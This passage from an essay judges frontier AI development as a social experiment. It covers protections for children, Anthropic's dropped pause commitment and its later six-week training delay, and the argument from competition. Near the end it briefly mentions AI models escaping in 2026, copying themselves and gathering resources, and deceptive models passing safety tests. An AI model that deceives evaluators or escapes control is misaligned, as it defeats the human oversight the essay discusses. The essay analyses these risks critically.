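Ordinary people have some influence over AI development, but mostly from outside the companies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Eleven days later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit that practice. The protest may have helped, but participants in an experiment shouldn't have to protest to influence its design. Nor can anyone fully withdraw. Users can close their accounts, but they would still be exposed to the risk that AI kills everyone.

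### Children, hazards and profits

Children are the clearest test of condition 14. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

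These are real improvements, although they came after millions of children had started using chatbots. They also work only when a company knows who its users are, and Mollen observes that it is hard to protect vulnerable people in a real-world test if nobody can identify them. Age checks cannot protect children from a catastrophe, in which they would lose more years of life than adults would. Van de Poel would accept their exposure if they particularly benefited from the technology. A child might gain more than a pensioner from future medicine, but this becomes a weaker justification as the risk of death rises.

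The benefits of frontier AI are widespread but uneven. Many people use chatbots for free, which is more than most drug companies offer, but founders and shareholders stand to gain fortunes. People can also bear the risks without getting the benefits. A Kenyan researcher who lost access to Anthropic's newest models under the Commerce Department's order, for example, would still have faced her share of any catastrophic risk. Mollen adds that companies may prefer to test where regulators are weakest, which would put the most risk on people with the least protection.

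Reversibility depends on the kind of harm. A developer can correct false legal advice and pay for the loss. It can't restore a translator's lost career, though it could compensate her, and no AI company has a general scheme for such compensation. If a catastrophe killed everyone, condition 16 could not be met.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic once had a rule for when to stop training its models, set out in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one needed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. Many drug trials have similar stopping rules, which researchers write in advance because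 they may find it hard to stop once they have invested years of work.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The full argument is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

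1. The danger to society depends on what all the developers do together.
2. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.
4. So a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also gave two practical reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Unclear tests are a serious problem for any stopping rule. Unlike a doctor, who can count strokes among her patients, an AI company may not be able to tell whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

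Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. These promises apply when stopping would set the company back relatively little in the race, whereas the old promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

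On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The wait would be at least six weeks, and the company promised to extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had forced the decision, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It had separately held back the general release of some models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.

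This is good evidence that a single company can slow down. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, although a one-day price change is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. But six weeks is a short delay, and the company chose when to start it and will judge for itself when to end it. Amodei still calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

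### Could a doctor use the same excuse?

Helen, an imaginary cardiologist, is testing a new drug when several of her patients have strokes. A rival hospital is testing a similar drug less carefully. Helen tells her review board that she should continue, because otherwise the rival will finish first and nobody will benefit from her safety research. The board would stop the trial, because the Nuremberg Code makes no exception for rivals and stopping would protect Helen's patients whatever happened at the other hospital.

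The excuse is better for AI, because the same people are exposed to every developer's models. If Anthropic stopped, the public would still face the danger from OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies. A closer comparison is two laboratories in one town that both work on a deadly virus. Suppose the careful laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape that kills everyone in the town, and the careless one, independently, has a 4% chance. With both open, the total risk is about 5.9%. If the careful laboratory closes, the risk falls to 4%, so closing it removes about a third of the risk even though the other stays open.

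The careful laboratory could still make the town safer by staying open, but only if its example and research halved the other laboratory's risk, to about 2%. Anthropic's defence depends on a similar effect on its rivals. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He also thinks carefully built AI will be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly.

There is some evidence for the effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and governments later built laws on the same idea. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. If other companies followed Anthropic when it promised to pause, they may also follow it now that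 it has withdrawn the promise.

Nobody has measured whether the good influence outweighs the added danger, and a company in the race is poorly placed to judge. Drug trials face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, so in many large ones an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. That way the decision doesn't rest with people who need the drug to succeed. Amodei has suggested a comparable arrangement, a law letting a federal centre decide when developers must pause. This would also address his worry about rivals, at least American ones. Until such a body exists, the competition excuse supports rules that bind every company, but only weakly supports letting each company decide for itself.

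### Conditions without weights

Van de Poel doesn't specify how many of his conditions an experiment must meet, or which ones. He treats each as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and says the list is "not intended as a checklist". In *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), the philosopher John Danaher asks whether some conditions are essential and whether society may discard others for the sake of progress. An AI company could argue that competition is a strong enough reason to override condition 3, and nothing in the framework shows that the company is wrong.

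Some of the conditions depend on others. Monitoring protects nobody if the developer won't act on the results, and compensation is possible only if people survive to receive it. Containment and willingness to stop are therefore essential when the risk is catastrophic, however well a company meets the other conditions. A developer could reasonably accept weaker containment in return for faster learning if the risk is only that a chatbot sometimes gives poor cooking advice.

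Danaher also doubted that the framework was practical for digital products. He noted that a new cancer drug needs years of trials, but Apple could simply launch the iPhone. He thought changing this would require a major cultural and political shift. The laws in California, New York and Europe suggest that this shift has begun, though they require far less than the framework's sixteen conditions.

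### Unlikely scenarios and errors nobody survives

Mollen suggests that worries about superintelligence may belong with grey goo, van de Poel's example of an unlikely scenario that distracts people from more important problems. The concern about distraction is reasonable, since a regulator who spends all her time on extinction may neglect the risks chatbots pose to children. But dismissing a scenario as unlikely requires estimating its probability, and van de Poel's framework is for technologies whose effects are hard to estimate. Drexler himself played down grey goo, whereas some people building frontier AI still put the risk of disaster at 10% or more.

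If that risk is real, the framework has a deeper limit. Conditions 5 to 7 rely on trial and error, which fails if a mistake leaves nobody to correct it. Asbestos killed many people, but the survivors could ban it.

The physicists who worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere were worried about a mistake of this kind. By the standards of the sixteen conditions, the people who prepared the test, known as Trinity, did several things right before July 1945. They chose a remote site in the New Mexico desert, surrounded the bomb with instruments, and rehearsed in May with about 100 tons of ordinary explosive. (They did much less for nearby families, whom nobody warned about the fallout.)

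None of these precautions would have helped against a burning atmosphere. The rehearsal was far too cool to test for that danger, nobody would have survived to read the instruments, and no one can stop a nuclear explosion halfway. The only useful protection was condition 1, learning by other means, in this case by calculation. But Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know that ignition was impossible when they went ahead. The report that called for further work dates from 1946, so they can't have read it in that form before the test, but it shows that its authors still had doubts a year later.

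He finds a similar tone in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released it. The comparison exaggerates the danger of GPT-4, which was fairly weak by today's standards. It also leaves out an advantage AI developers have over the physicists. A bomb either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't, whereas AI models may misbehave in small ways before they can do so in large ones. Developers can learn from errors that everyone survived, such as the escapes of 2026.

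In another respect AI developers are worse off than the physicists, who could use laws they understood to calculate how much heat the air would produce and lose. The developers have no such theory and have to rely largely on tests, which a deceptive model might pass. Anthropic recommends that once models become capable enough, every developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This comes close to Häggström's demand for proof of safety before release. But the company says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations unilaterally.
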